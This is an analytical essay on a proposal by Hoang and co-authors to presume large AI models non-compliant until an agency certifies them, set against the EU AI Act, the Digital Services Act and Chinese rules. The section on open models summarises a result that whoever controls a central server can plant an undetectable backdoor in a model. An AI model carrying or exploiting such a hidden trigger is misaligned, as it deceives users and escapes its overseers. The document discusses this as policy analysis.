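| Presumption of non-compliance | Prove that the model complies with the law | Independent agencies |
| AI Act, high-risk products | Pass a conformity assessment | An outside body |
| AI Act, most sensitive uses | Carry out its own conformity assessment | The company |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Document the model and, for the most powerful, assess systemic risks | The company |
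| Digital Services Act | Assess features likely to have a critical effect on risks | The platform |

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for sensitive uses and August 2028 for products. Commission européenne's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil modifiant les règlements* (2025) presents this as a simplification of how the Act is applied. The amending law, *Règlement (UE) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the *Journal officiel de l'Union européenne* on 24 July 2026. Most of the high-risk rules, the part of EU law that most resembles Hoang's proposal, have therefore not yet taken effect.

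### Cost, competition and proof

Cigref and Numeum's *Guide de mise en œuvre de l'AI Act* (2025) calls compliance with the AI Act a sizeable challenge and says this is why the rules are being introduced gradually. The two associations represent large companies that use digital technology and firms that sell it, so they have an interest in lighter rules. But certifying every large model would clearly cost companies more than complying with the current Act.

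Hoang and his co-authors expect secure models to be considerably less accurate, and they accept that loss. By comparing AI with other industries, they imply that society already makes similar sacrifices for safety. The comparison is imperfect because AI companies change their models every few months, while a manufacturer may build the same aircraft for decades. An agency would have to certify each new version or decide which changes are too small to matter.

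The cost could also fall more heavily on small firms. El-Mhamdi and colleagues themselves cite a concern that large groups could use strict privacy requirements to exclude smaller firms that lack the staff to meet them. A certificate could have the same effect and strengthen the companies Hoang most wants to restrain, unless the agency made the procedure cheap for small developers.

Another objection is that Europe would fall behind countries with looser rules. In the paper, Hoang and his co-authors answer that the "AI race" is largely hype and that the Chinese government seems to value control more than fast deployment. This was a reasonable reading in 2023, when China began to require security assessments and registration for many public chatbots. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have since become strong competitors, which suggests that checks before release need not ruin an industry.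 But the Chinese checks are largely about political content and are probably much easier to meet than a requirement to prove that a model can't leak or be poisoned.

A French copyright bill would similarly reverse the burden of proof by presuming that an AI provider had used protected works. In an amendment at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, politicians opposed this as an attack on the rights of the defence and the presumption of innocence. The objection has less force against Hoang's proposal, because a company without a certificate merely has to wait, whereas a copyright presumption can make a company liable for something it may not have done. Drug manufacturers also have to run clinical trials, and this is not seen as treating them as criminals.

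The hardest problem is deciding what would count as proof. If a developer had to guarantee that its model could never leak data or be manipulated, then by the authors' argument no accurate large model would pass, and the presumption would amount to a ban. Drug regulators require less, approving medicines with known side effects when trials show that the benefits are greater. An AI agency could likewise set a tolerable rate of leaks and test for it, but it would then rely on the kind of testing that the authors consider inadequate. They don't propose a threshold, so it is hard to say how strict their system would be.

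### A pause, OpenAI, open models and monopolies

On *Le Futurologue*, Thürler asked Hoang about OpenAI, open source, monopolies, a pause in AI and whether legislation can keep up. My Podcast Data lists only the questions, so the paper is a better guide to his views, although he wrote it with seven co-authors.

The paper calls for a moratorium on the large-scale deployment and sale of large AI models, by public bodies as well as companies. The open letter of March 2023, by contrast, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Hoang and his co-authors would let research continue, and their moratorium has no end date. It also covers any large model trained mostly on varied data from users, which would include the recommendation algorithms of the big platforms. At a minimum, they want people to disapprove of the wide use of such models.

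Nothing close to a moratorium on the AI industry's products has happened. In August 2026, the New York Times podcast episode *OpenAI's Two-Week Pause* described a two-week pause at OpenAI as the first known case of a major laboratory voluntarily slowing down.

Most of Hoang's criticism of OpenAI in these sources applies to the whole industry. The paper criticizes OpenAI, Microsoft and Google for deploying their chatbots widely without enough auditing. It calls the use of hidden instructions to keep ChatGPT and Microsoft's chatbot safe "poor engineering". His 2023 remark about emails was more specific to OpenAI, but it would apply equally to any company whose chatbot people use at work.

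The paper doesn't directly judge open-source models, but it objects to secrecy and calls for decentralised development that outsiders can verify. One reason is a mathematical result showing that whoever controls a central server can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, and that outsiders have no practical way of finding it by questioning the model. Hoang has also followed this principle in his own work on Tournesol, which is free and open-source, as Télécom Paris notes. However, the proposed moratorium makes no exception for open models. Publishing a model's parameters doesn't reveal its training data, and no agency can withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

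The same fear of central control is the closest the paper comes to a position on monopolies. The authors also worry about large companies' influence over research. They ask scientists and journalists to look for conflicts of interest behind claims that an AI system is safe or private. They report that Google's internal approval process long delayed the paper because one of them also worked there. Their advice applies to the paper too, since it lists Hoang and two co-authors as members of Calicarpa, the security company.

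Hoang's proposal would also make AI companies bear the consequences when the authorities are slow. Under a presumption of non-compliance, a new AI model would stay off the market until the agency reached a decision. By contrast, X kept operating in the EU after the Commission opened proceedings against it under the Digital Services Act in December 2023, and the Commission did not impose its first fine, of €120 million, until December 2025.
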